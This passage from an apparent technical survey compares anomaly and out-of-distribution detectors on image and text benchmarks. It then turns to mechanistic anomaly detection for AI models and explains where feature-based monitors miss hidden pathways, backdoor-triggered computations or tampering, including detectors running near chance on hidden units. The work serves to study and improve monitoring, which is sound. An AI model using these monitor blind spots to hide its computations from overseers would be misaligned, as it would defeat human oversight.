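| All of CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 0.799 | 0.535 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 0.822 | 0.491 |

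Deep SVDD is close to chance throughout, even on handwritten digits. The implementation is probably not at fault, because the same code reached 0.908 on MVTec-AD, a set of product photographs in which the anomalies are damaged items. OpenOOD includes MVTec-AD mainly to check that its anomaly detectors work. The detector handles one kind of product at a time there, whereas in the other tests it has to treat six to a hundred classes as one group around a single center.

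Ignoring the class labels cannot fully explain Deep SVDD's low scores, because CutPaste, which learns from images with a patch cut out and pasted elsewhere, also ignores them and still scored 0.803 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Deep SVDD may also have collapsed, mapping every input to one point. Chong and colleagues saw this happen at a learning rate of 0.1, the rate in OpenOOD's common training recipe. If OpenOOD used this recipe for Deep SVDD, a lower rate might have given better scores.

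The comparison also favors kNN because it used features from a classifier trained to separate the normal classes, while Deep SVDD did not use the labels. MVTec-AD is a fairer comparison because no method has class labels to learn from. PatchCore, which stores features of normal images and looks for the nearest ones, scored 0.980 on it and Deep SVDD scored 0.908. This lead is far smaller than the one nearest-neighbor search had in the tests with many classes. PatchCore was also slow, and exceeded the 48-hour time limit on all the other benchmarks.

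### The comparison of March 2026

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares a new detector with kNN and others on the networks and test sets of OpenOOD v1.5. The detector divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster, which together define a box. A new input's score is the number of its features that fall outside the best-fitting box of its predicted class. An aggregated version combines the scores for all classes according to the probabilities the network assigns them.

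They also include results for two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs with ImageNet-1K as the normal data.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 0.711 / 0.902 | 0.741 / 0.908 | 0.716 / 0.894 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 / 0.743 | 0.790 / 0.926 | 0.752 / 0.915 |
| RMDS, a refined Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 / 0.864 | 0.801 / 0.926 | 0.783 / 0.923 |
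| Highest class probability | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.735 / 0.860 | 0.768 / 0.863 |
| ASH | 0.782 / 0.957 | 0.532 / 0.516 | 0.465 / 0.446 |
| Boxes, aggregated count | 0.786 / 0.951 | 0.823 / 0.920 | 0.830 / 0.930 |

Mahalanobis distance does far worse than kNN on the ResNet-50 but better on both transformers. In contrast, Sun and colleagues found that kNN won on all four test sets with their transformer. They used the same architecture, ViT-B/16, but the test sets differed and the weights may have too. The type of network alone therefore doesn't determine which detector will win. Both detectors take little compute to try once someone has extracted the features, so a builder can fit both and compare them on held-out anomalies.

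ASH's far-OOD AUROC drops from 0.957 to about chance when the network changes from a ResNet to a transformer, while kNN's stays between 0.89 and 0.91 on all three networks. A builder who will replace the network from time to time may prefer this consistency to a higher score on one network.

The aggregated box detector beats kNN in seven of the eight near-OOD and far-OOD comparisons on ResNets. The exception is near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where it scores 0.800 against 0.802. This is less of a defeat for nearest neighbors than it appears, because the box detector also uses features from convolutional layers before the penultimate one. Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested the boxes without aggregation on penultimate features alone:

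| Normal data | Boxes, penultimate layer only | Boxes, with two more layers | kNN, penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near / far | 0.900 / 0.925 | 0.907 / 0.945 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100, near / far | 0.796 / 0.835 | 0.775 / 0.880 | 0.802 / 0.824 |

On penultimate features, the box detector and kNN differ by about one point at most, and kNN is ahead in three of the four comparisons. The extra layers account for most of the box detector's advantage on far-OOD images. They also lower its near-OOD score for CIFAR-100, and using more of them lowers it further. kNN might gain as much from the extra layers, but the paper's comparison doesn't include kNN with those layers.

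On ImageNet-1K, another part of the advantage comes from weighting by the network's class probabilities, which raised the box detector's performance from 0.755 to 0.786 on near-OOD data and from 0.918 to 0.951 on far-OOD data. With many similar classes, the network's top prediction is often uncertain, so comparing an input only with the boxes of that class is risky.

Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use OpenOOD's validation anomalies to tune their detector, but they did compare design choices on the CIFAR test sets. The version they adopted was not the one with the highest scores. In their ResNet-50 results, SCALE, a successor to ASH, does better than their detector, scoring 0.814 on near-OOD data and 0.965 on far-OOD data.

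Like OpenOOD v1.5, Yahiaoui and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 of 71% for kNN on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K means that a threshold catching 95% of the anomalies also flags 71% of normal images. Even SCALE flags 60%. No detector in the comparison could catch nearly all near-OOD images without raising more alarms than reviewers could handle.

### Text

*Text-ADBench* (2025) tests detectors on eight text datasets. It turns each text into a feature vector with a large language model, then fits an ordinary anomaly detector to the vectors. The detectors include kNN, LOF, a one-class SVM, an isolation forest, kernel density estimation and Deep SVDD.

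kNN had the best average performance, though no detector was best on every dataset. Deep SVDD and two other detectors that train a neural network of their own had no advantage over the simpler methods. This agrees with the image results, although text and images differ a great deal. A good feature vector leaves little for a second network to learn, and training that network on normal data alone may discard information that would have revealed an anomaly.

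In most cases, detectors also did better with features from the end-of-text token than with features averaged over all tokens. Mean pooling is therefore a poor default for a text detector, even when the anomaly concerns the whole text.

*Text-ADBench* also found that its tables of scores are strongly low-rank, meaning that a few underlying factors explain most of the variation. In the simplest case, each score would be the product of one number for the language model and one for the dataset, so a new model that scored 10% higher than an old one on one dataset would score 10% higher on all of them. Real scores are less regular, but someone with results for many models can test a new model on a few datasets and estimate its scores on the rest.

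### When pretraining has already covered the "novel" classes

In a benchmark, a class counts as novel if it is missing from the normal data, but a pretrained network may have learned about that class during pretraining. This pretraining leakage can make a detector look better at finding unfamiliar things than it is.

The CIFAR results above mostly avoid this problem because the networks were trained only on the normal dataset. The tests that split one dataset by class are especially well controlled, since the normal and anomalous images come from the same source and the network was trained only on the normal ones. kNN's scores on these tests, from 0.741 on Tiny ImageNet to 0.975 on MNIST, are good evidence that it can detect classes the network wasn't trained on.

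Leakage is a bigger risk with large pretrained encoders. The 980 categories in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection than ImageNet-1K. An encoder trained on ImageNet-21K has usually learned to recognize these categories, so its features may separate them from the normal classes for that reason alone. Sun and colleagues used a vision transformer that carries a similar risk. They describe it as fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, which implies earlier training that may have included some of the test categories.

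Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2 with a simple classifier on top and found that it beat an ordinary supervised network of the same architecture in every OOD comparison. They used scores based on the classifier's output rather than kNN. With either method, the benchmark cannot show whether the gain comes from better general-purpose features or from pretraining on many images of the supposedly novel classes.

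Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on normal images and a separate set of example outliers, gives a rough idea of how much related images can help. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues drew the outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appear in the test data. The near-OOD AUROC was 0.883, compared with 0.811 for the best post-hoc method, probably because one of the near-OOD sets, Tiny ImageNet, resembles the training outliers. On far-OOD data, which looks different from the training outliers, the score was 0.814, below kNN's 0.824. Ordinary pretraining may have a smaller effect because it does not tell a network which images are outliers, but it may include the test classes, which this experiment excluded.

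In tests where one CIFAR-10 class is normal and the other nine are anomalies, Chong and colleagues' one-class SVM on pretrained features scored about ten points higher than the original Deep SVDD, which was trained without outside images. CIFAR-10's classes are common objects and animals, such as trucks, dogs and frogs, which most large image collections include. A pretrained network has probably already learned to tell them apart, so the ten-point gap reflects the value of outside data as well as the quality of the detector.

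The advantage shrinks when the classes are more specialized. In Yang and colleagues' single-domain collections, kNN on the released DINOv2 features averaged only 0.65 for new classes. Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause, since such classes also differ in fine details. Whatever the cause, a builder in a specialized field can expect scores closer to 0.65 than to those on everyday photographs.

The same question applies to language models. They have trained on so much text that a topic labeled as novel in a text benchmark is unlikely to be new to the model that computes the features.

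Leakage matters when someone takes the score as evidence that the detector will catch kinds of anomalies that no network has been trained on. It doesn't make the detector less useful if the encoder was also trained on the kinds of anomalies that appear in deployment. One way to check for leakage is to compare the pretrained encoder with a network trained only on the normal data, using anomalies collected after the encoder's training ended.

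### Scores by detector and setting

The last table lists the AUROCs. Where a cell has two, the first is for near-OOD and the second for far-OOD. A dash marks a missing score. Rows differ in their networks, anomalies and tuning, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

kNN is a reasonable first choice for network features, with Mahalanobis distance as a second detector to try, especially on transformers. The highest class probability is worth including as a baseline when the monitored model is a classifier, since it costs almost nothing and beats kNN on the hardest ImageNet test. The evidence on one-class SVMs and isolation forests is thinner. For image features from a classifier, it comes from a single comparison with one setting each.

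| Setting | kNN | LOF | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Deep SVDD | Mahalanobis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive network, far-OOD | 0.979 | 0.935 | 0.652 | 0.770 | – | 0.972 | Sun and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 0.905 / 0.928 | – | – | – | 0.564 / 0.589 | 0.665 / 0.888 | *OpenOOD* |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary network | 0.799 / 0.822 | – | – | – | 0.535 / 0.491 | 0.514 / 0.701 | *OpenOOD* |
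| Six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four | 0.869 | – | – | – | 0.484 | 0.429 | *OpenOOD* |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 0.711 / 0.902 | – | – | – | – | 0.554 / 0.743 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 0.741 / 0.908 | – | – | – | – | 0.790 / 0.926 | Yahiaoui and colleagues |
| One CIFAR-10 class, pretrained ResNet-18 | – | – | 0.753 | – | 0.679 | – | Chong and colleagues |
| Damaged products | 0.980 (PatchCore) | – | – | – | 0.908 | – | *OpenOOD* |
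| New classes in a narrow domain, released DINOv2 | 0.65 | – | – | – | – | – | Yang and colleagues |
| Text, language model features | best average | below kNN | below kNN | below kNN | below kNN | – | *Text-ADBench* |

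## Finding out whether a miss is the detector's fault or the features'

A detector can miss an anomaly for two reasons. The anomaly's features may be the same as those of normal inputs, in which case the builder needs another layer or another network. Or the features may differ but the anomaly score may not reflect the difference, in which case a better detector could help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, gives a way to tell these cases apart, which requires some examples of the missed anomalies.

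### The test

1. Record the features of normal inputs and of the missed anomalies, and set part of each group aside.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and compute its AUROC on the part set aside. Li and colleagues call this classifier the Oracle, because it has seen OOD examples and a real detector has not. They attribute what it fails to separate (1 minus its AUROC) to indistinguishable features.
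3. Run PCA on the normal and OOD features together. Keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number works best, and compute the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on those alone. They attribute the gain over the full vector to irrelevant features.

Irrelevant features hurt detection because a distance adds up deviations in every direction. Suppose normal inputs have 512 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in the first feature.

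| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on all 512 features | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the first 32 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the first one | 0.97 |
| Ideal linear classifier | 0.98 |

The features contain nearly everything needed to find these inputs, yet the detector on the full vector does little better than chance.

### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues ran the test on two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet-1K's. Keeping the best components raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier.

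A builder without OOD examples cannot choose the components this way. With the smaller transformer, the 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but considerably worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Two refinements of Mahalanobis distance are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data, but they gave the transformers little or no improvement.

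A one-dimensional example from the paper shows why the choice doesn't transfer. Normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from the normal mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring them by their distance from a point far to the left gives 0.92, because larger values then always get higher anomaly scores. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2, scoring from that same point would give 0.08.

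As an example of indistinguishable features, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. With dogs as the anomalies, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Feature collapse is a plausible cause, since the network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs. The evidence for it is a plot in which cats and dogs overlap almost entirely, but the plot has only two dimensions and the network's penultimate layer has 512. Training a linear classifier to separate cats from dogs using all 512 would be a better check.

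The problem shrinks only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, and even with the largest version of DINOv2, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%.

### What carries over to nearest neighbors

If the linear classifier succeeds, the features contain the information needed to detect the anomalies. If it fails, they may still contain it. The classifier's remaining error is therefore not a lower limit for every feature-based method, although Li and colleagues describe it as irreducible. Suppose there is only one feature, and its value is near 0 for normal inputs, near −5 for half of the OOD inputs and near 5 for the other half. A linear score can only rise or only fall as the feature increases, so it ranks half of the OOD inputs on the wrong side of the normal inputs and gets an AUROC of 0.5. The distance to the nearest normal example separates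 the two groups perfectly.

A nonlinear classifier is therefore a useful second check. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) trained networks on 6 classes of CIFAR-10 or 80 of CIFAR-100 and treated the other classes as anomalies. For the check, he used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which, unlike an isolation forest, learns from labeled examples of both the known classes and the anomalies. Max logit, in the table below, is the network's highest raw class output, and a low value means the input is unusual. For the last row, he trained the network itself on all the classes, including those treated as anomalies.

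| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| LOF | 0.443 | 0.441 |
| Max logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Random forest with labeled anomalies | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| The same, on a network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary features contain far more information than LOF or the isolation forest uses. On CIFAR-100, the random forest is only 7 points ahead of max logit, and training on the unknown classes adds 2 more. When Garrepalli trained the random forest to name the known classes as well, its AUROC on the same CIFAR-100 features rose from 0.789 to 0.803. The lower score was therefore not an upper limit, although he too treats such results as upper limits.

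He also trained networks to both classify and reconstruct the image. On CIFAR-10, adding reconstruction raised the random forest's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983 but max logit's only from 0.776 to 0.787. Max logit alone would have made the new features look hardly better.

The finding about irrelevant features also applies to kNN distance, which sums squared differences over all the features. The size of the effect may differ, because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread in each direction and so gives nearly constant directions as much weight as the others. Li and colleagues gradually removed this rescaling for a ResNet-50 by replacing the covariance matrix with the identity matrix. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, even though the fit to normal data got worse. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar gap between trained classifiers and unsupervised detectors on other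 data, and also attributes it to the rescaling.

Part of the 10-point loss is therefore probably specific to Mahalanobis distance, at least on ResNets. On transformers, Yahiaoui and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance outperformed kNN, so kNN may not lose less there. A builder who uses kNN can measure its loss by replacing Mahalanobis distance with kNN distance in step 3. Repeating the step with PCA on normal features alone also helps, since some of the gain may come from using fewer dimensions rather than from knowing the anomalies.

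A classifier's failure is also evidence only about the layer that supplied its features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), in defense of Mahalanobis distance, argues that if OOD inputs differ from normal ones only in what an early layer captures, the late layer's features have the same distribution for both, and no detector on that layer can beat chance. It proposes combining distances from several layers. For networks that locate objects in a picture, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) recommends using the deepest layer before the parts that serve only the known classes.

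Information can even disappear within the penultimate layer. Many image networks compute each feature at several positions and average the results. The values 0, 0, 0 and 8 have the same average as 2, 2, 2 and 2, so a detector that uses the averages cannot distinguish a strong response at one position from a weak response at all of them. *Catalyst* adds statistics from before the averaging to existing scores and reports consistent improvements. Running the linear classifier at several layers, and before and after averaging, shows where the difference disappears.

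### Ways to misread the result

The test set may be at fault. *Decodable but Not Detectable* traces one benchmark's bad result to a class that the network had trained on but the benchmark counted as OOD. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to look at the test images before changing the detector.

A miss can also mean that the detector's score ranks anomalies as more normal than normal inputs. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) applied Mahalanobis distance to measurements of how a language model's features change from layer to layer. The AUROCs were 0.457 on toxic chat messages and 0.444 on hate speech, so the anomalies tended to lie closer to the normal mean than normal texts did. Using labeled examples to choose the score's direction for each of four tasks raised the average AUROC from 0.575 to 0.625. Correcting such a detector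 takes a few labeled anomalies rather than new features.

The linear classifier's score can be misleadingly high. If all the OOD images come from one collection, the classifier may learn that collection's typical lighting or cropping, and testing it on other images from the same collection will not reveal this. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) fits detectors on some OOD collections and tests them on a held-out one. Using more fitted directions raised the detectors' scores on the familiar collections but not on the held-out one. A better detector therefore cannot close the whole gap between a detector and a trained classifier. Li and colleagues saw the same limit when they trained a network to classify images as keyboards, porcupines or a third class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the third class, but not hamsters and mice.

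The verdict also depends on which detector serves as the comparison. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, turns the diagnosis into a rule:

- If the linear classifier's AUROC is below 0.55, the features are at fault.
- If it is at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above the average of 15 detectors, the detectors are at fault.
- Otherwise the result is mixed.

By the rule, the detectors were at fault on two tasks. When *MOOD* used the single best detector instead of the average, the verdict on both changed to mixed. A builder should compare the classifier with the best detector, since a large gap between the classifier and the average detector may only mean that some of the fifteen detectors are bad.

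### Missing familiar features or new ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for many misses. They propose that max logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network learns features that help it recognize its training classes. A new kind of object activates fewer of them, so the highest class output falls.

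They found that images of known CIFAR-10 classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, on average, and images of new classes about six. To see which features mattered, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, blurred the object in each picture, and recorded which features changed. Then they broke down the scores of 857 images of new objects. In the image scored as most unusual, the class output was about 7.5 below its normal average. Features that respond to the known object and raise the output for its class accounted for 6.2 of that drop. These features also explained nearly all the variation in scores across the 857 images.

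Three predictions also held up:

- Hiding a known object should cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on more classes should help, because it gives the network more features to miss. Adding 80 classes of CIFAR-100 to the original ten raised the AUROC of max logit from 0.757 to 0.886.
- Max logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, which does not consider which features matter for which class. With six CIFAR-10 classes as normal, the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.

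The third result is weak support, because Mahalanobis distance has other faults that could explain the result. In *OpenOOD*'s version of that test, kNN distance scored 0.869, close to max logit's score here, although the networks differed. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) adds some support by finding that anomalies are harder to detect when they share more features with the training data, but a detector that responded to new features would also have this difficulty.

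The hypothesis is about max logit and applies only partly to distances. A feature with little weight for a class has little effect on that class's logit, but a change in any feature affects the distance. Suppose a network has three features, for wheels, wings and fur, and a truck gives (10, 0, 0). A photograph of a truck next to an unfamiliar furry animal might give (10, 0, 6). If the "truck" logit depends only on wheels, it stays the same, and max logit misses the animal. Dietterich and Guyer predict this failure for any image with both a familiar and a new object. The distance to the nearest truck rises to 6, so kNN could still detect the animal.

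If the network has no feature that responds to the new object, the photograph gives (10, 0, 0) and both detectors miss it. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. This removes the truck from the comparison, so the absence of familiar features can be detected again.

Their evidence on activation strength does not hold for every network, as Müller and Hein's measurements of vector length show. kNN distance also often works better when the vectors are scaled to the same length, so their direction evidently carries a good deal of the signal.

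Later work tries to use the information that familiarity leaves out. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) adds a score for the parts of an input that the learned features cannot explain, and reports fewer missed anomalies. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that some useful information is lost at the last layer, where small weights shrink the features that are not needed for a class. Its detector uses the features from both before and after this weighting, and removing either set made it worse.

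Neither idea helps when a new class activates the same features as a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the familiarity trap, in which networks confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones.

### The case for measuring distance anyway

Li and colleagues are right that an input can have unusual features without coming from a different source, and vice versa, but every alternative also needs an assumption. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which out-of-distribution data matter. For someone building a detector, the practical question is whether the anomalies that matter have unusual features.

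Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with these artefacts as anomalies. Mahalanobis distance on features from an early layer had an average AUROC of 0.75 over two networks and two datasets. Using the highest class probability as the anomaly score gave 0.52, partly because a ruler could make the network more confident in its diagnosis.

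The order reversed when Anthony and Kamnitsas measured how well each score separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones, with averages of 0.56 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.64 for the class probability. A network can classify an unusual image correctly, so some apparent misses come from using a distance to predict errors. They recommend applying both scores in turn. The predictions that passed both were the most trustworthy, but this approach rejected more images.

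## Why an unusual computation need not give unusual features

Paul Christiano gave the task of detecting novel computations a more formal definition in ARC's 2022 post. He starts with a function f, made up of the model and some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will look safe on camera. On a reference set D, f(x) varies around its mean E[f], and certain reasons explain this variation. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the deviation

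f(x*) − E[f]

comes from those same reasons and how much from new ones.

"Reason" has no precise meaning yet. ARC wants an explanation in terms of the model's weights and the distribution of inputs, but says it lacks an adequate notion of explanation. Erik Jenner adds in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. For now, whoever builds a detector has to decide for each task what the answer normally depends on.

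None of the four detectors estimates such reasons. Each one computes

s(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ(x) stands for the chosen features and g for the fitted detector. kNN distance, one-class SVMs, Deep SVDD and isolation forests differ only in g. How the earlier layers arrived at φ(x), and what the later layers do with it, have no separate effect on the score. A new computation therefore raises the score only if it changes φ(x) in a way that g treats as unusual.

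### Two routes to the same features

In one of ARC's examples, a language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It may do so because it classifies the first statement as true or because it classifies the second as true. Suppose that one layer holds a number for each statement, 1 for true and 0 for false, and the next layer holds only their sum. The sum is 1 whether only the first statement is true or only the second is. A detector on the sum gets the same value in both cases, so no choice of k, kernel or number of trees can separate them.

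Different prompts are unlikely to have exactly the same features if the features are a language model's complete hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the proof holds "almost surely" and for real numbers, whereas actual models compute with finite precision. Features can still match after the detector's builder averages them over tokens or drops some dimensions.

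The theorem also sets no minimum distance between two states. It applies even to two prompts that the model handles in the same way, so a difference between states does not by itself indicate a different computation.

### Differences that ordinary variation hides

In a deterministic network, the full state at a layer determines everything the network computes afterwards. For a language model, the full state means the features at every token position, because later layers can use all of them. If the network processes two inputs differently after some layer, their full states at that layer must already differ. If a detector had access to the full state and still missed the difference, its distance measure gave the difference too little weight. If the detector was fitted on features from only one position or on an average over positions, that selection or averaging may have removed the difference.

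A small difference in state can have a large effect on the answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, demonstrate this by adding hidden units to pretrained language models. Each unit computes

ReLU(u · x − t),

where x is the state at a later layer and u is a fixed direction. They set the threshold t slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them. Once a state passes the threshold by one standard deviation, the unit shifts the model's preference between two answers by about 3 logits. Yet a distance may hardly register the change, because it also adds up the ordinary variation in every other direction.

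### Differences that do not affect the answer

Features can also be very unusual in ways that do not affect the rest of the network. A detector then raises an alarm even though the computation is normal.

Liu and Chen measured this on a small artificial classifier. They made harmless changes to its internal state, in directions that later computation ignores, and harmful changes that activated a hidden pathway. At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful changes, kNN distance also flagged 95% of the harmless ones and Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them, so an alarm from either detector was poor evidence that the network had used the pathway.

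### A worked example

A small network shows both kinds of error. Its output is a + b, where a and b are two features in the same layer. On every normal input, a = 1 and b = 0. The layer also has 100 other features that don't affect the output and are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3.

The squared difference between two independent noise values averages 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, so two normal inputs are typically √18 ≈ 4.24 apart. An input with a = 0 and b = 1 adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the squared distance. Doubling an input's noise instead raises the average squared difference per noise feature to 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45.

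| Input | a, b | Noise | Output | Typical distance to a normal input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1, 0 | 0.3 | 1 | √18 ≈ 4.24 |
| New route | 0, 1 | 0.3 | 1 | √20 ≈ 4.47 |
| Old route, doubled noise | 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | √45 ≈ 6.71 |

**kNN distance** ranks the doubled-noise input as by far the most unusual, although the network computes its answer in the normal way. It can also detect the new route, but less well when there are many noise features. With 50,000 reference inputs and k = 50, the added 2 is about twice the standard deviation of the squared score among normal inputs, so the AUROC is about 0.92. With 4,000 noise features, roughly the width of a language model layer, the AUROC falls to about 0.57.

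Scaling the vectors to length one changes the order of the typical distances, which become 1.34 for a normal input, 1.38 for doubled noise and 1.41 for the new route. kNN then separates the new route almost perfectly. This works because the noise is equally strong in every direction, so normal inputs differ mainly in length. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, and scaling does not remove that variation.

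**A one-class SVM** with a Gaussian kernel also depends on distances. With kernel width 4.24 and ν = 1, the mean similarity to the reference set is 0.61 for a normal input, 0.57 for the new route and 0.29 for doubled noise. The AUROC for the new route is about 0.87. A smaller ν changes the weights of the reference inputs, but every reference input has a = 1 and b = 0, so the new route lowers the similarity to each of them by the same 5%.

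**Deep SVDD** can detect the new route or miss it completely, depending on weights that the normal data do not determine. If the center is 1, the heads f = a and f = a + b both map every normal input exactly to the center. However, f = a puts the new route at a squared distance of 1, while f = a + b puts it at the center too. Weight decay slightly favors f = a, which has smaller weights, but training may stop before this has much effect. Both heads ignore the noise, so neither flags the doubled-noise input. Both have also collapsed to a single output on normal data, because a feature that always equals 1 works like a bias term.

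An isolation forest has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting the new route because a and b never vary in the reference set, but it tends to flag the doubled-noise input.

Mahalanobis distance would rank the inputs correctly if a and b varied slightly. With a standard deviation of 0.01 for each, the average squared distances from the mean are about 100 for a normal input, 400 for doubled noise and 20,100 for the new route. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) gives some support for relying on such low-variance directions, which helped separate OOD inputs and adversarial examples from normal ones in its image classifier.

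But the same low-variance directions contributed little to the classifier's answers. A classifier that used only the first 9 principal components was 94.1% accurate, and one that used only components 10 to 512 was 20.5% accurate. A distance that gives extra weight to low-variance directions may therefore catch a subtle change in how the network computes its answer, but it may also flag more differences that hardly affect the answer.

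### The four-cell test

To find out what a detector responds to, a builder should test it on all four combinations of familiar or new input and familiar or new computation, then compare the scores. The table shows these scores for the worked example, where ordinary noise is the familiar input and doubled noise is the new one. The scores are typical distances to a normal input.

| | Familiar computation | New computation |
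|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 4.24 | 4.47 |
| New input | 6.71 | 6.86 |

Comparisons within a row measure the response to the computation, and comparisons within a column measure the response to the input. Here the response to the input is about ten times as large. A detector of novel computations should have a high AUROC within both rows and an AUROC near 0.5 between familiar and new inputs in the left-hand column. A detector of novel inputs should show the reverse.

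A test that compares only normal inputs with inputs that are new in both respects cannot distinguish between the two kinds of detector. In the table, that comparison gives 4.24 against 6.86. The noise accounts for 94% of this gap, so the gap does not show that the detector is good at detecting the new computation.

All four cells below use ARC's question about two statements, where the model has to say whether at least one of them is true. Each cell shows one pair of statements. In the reference set, the questions are about cities, and only the first statement is true.

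| | Only the first statement is true | Only the second statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Paris is in France; Rome is in Spain | Rome is in Spain; Paris is in France |
| Chemistry | Gold is a metal; helium is a metal | Helium is a metal; gold is a metal |

The correct answer is "yes" everywhere, so the detector can't succeed by detecting the answer. Both columns contain the same statements in a different order, which keeps the wording familiar. The builder should include only questions the model answers correctly, and check what each answer depends on. Replacing the true statement with a false one should change the answer to "no", and replacing the false statement with another false one should leave it at "yes".

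This check doesn't show how different the two computations are. The model may judge both statements with the same components, so even a good detector may find little difference between the columns. The builder has to decide beforehand whether the computation counts as new when a different statement matters.

The top right cell, a familiar input with a new computation, is the hardest to fill. An input identical to one in the reference set would lead to an identical computation, so the input has to differ somehow. That difference should be as uninformative as possible to a detector given only the input. Fitting the same detector to features from a separate encoder is a useful check. If those features distinguish the top two cells as well as the model's own features do, the test doesn't show that the detector responds to the model's computation.

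Johnston and colleagues ran into this problem with prompts that always named Alice in the correct mode and Bob in the faulty one. A detector fitted to Alice prompts could succeed just by detecting that her name was missing, so they used 16 names for each character. They fitted the detectors to prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with twelve other names of each kind. Detection became harder on most tasks. The test questions were also harder, which made the inputs new in both modes. Adding easy questions in both modes, with names from the reference set for the correct mode, would come closer to filling the top row.

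Backdoors are another source of new computations, and ARC recommends them because the builder knows which mechanism produced each output. But the trigger also makes the input unusual. One control is to fit a separate detector to a copy of the model without the backdoor and use it to score the same triggered inputs. If the scores are just as high, the detector is responding to the trigger itself.

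A third option is activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state during a run, often with the state from another input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many such methods push the state outside its natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. A patched run may therefore get a high anomaly score because of the patch itself, not because its computation is unusual. For comparison, the builder needs other patches of similar size that leave the usual computation unchanged.

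Liu and Chen patched the models, kept the runs that produced the intended answer, and then switched off the hidden units. If the answer changed, it had depended on a hidden pathway. The runs whose answers changed and those whose answers didn't had all been patched, so a detector could not separate them just by detecting a patch. kNN distance mostly performed near or below chance at telling them apart.

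A detector that passes the four-cell test may still raise alarms about welcome behavior. In ARC's example, the reference set contains no attempted robberies. If the model later predicts that the diamond will look safe because a clever defense will stop a robber, that reason is as new relative to the reference set as camera tampering would be. Someone still has to investigate which one happened.

### Attribution features

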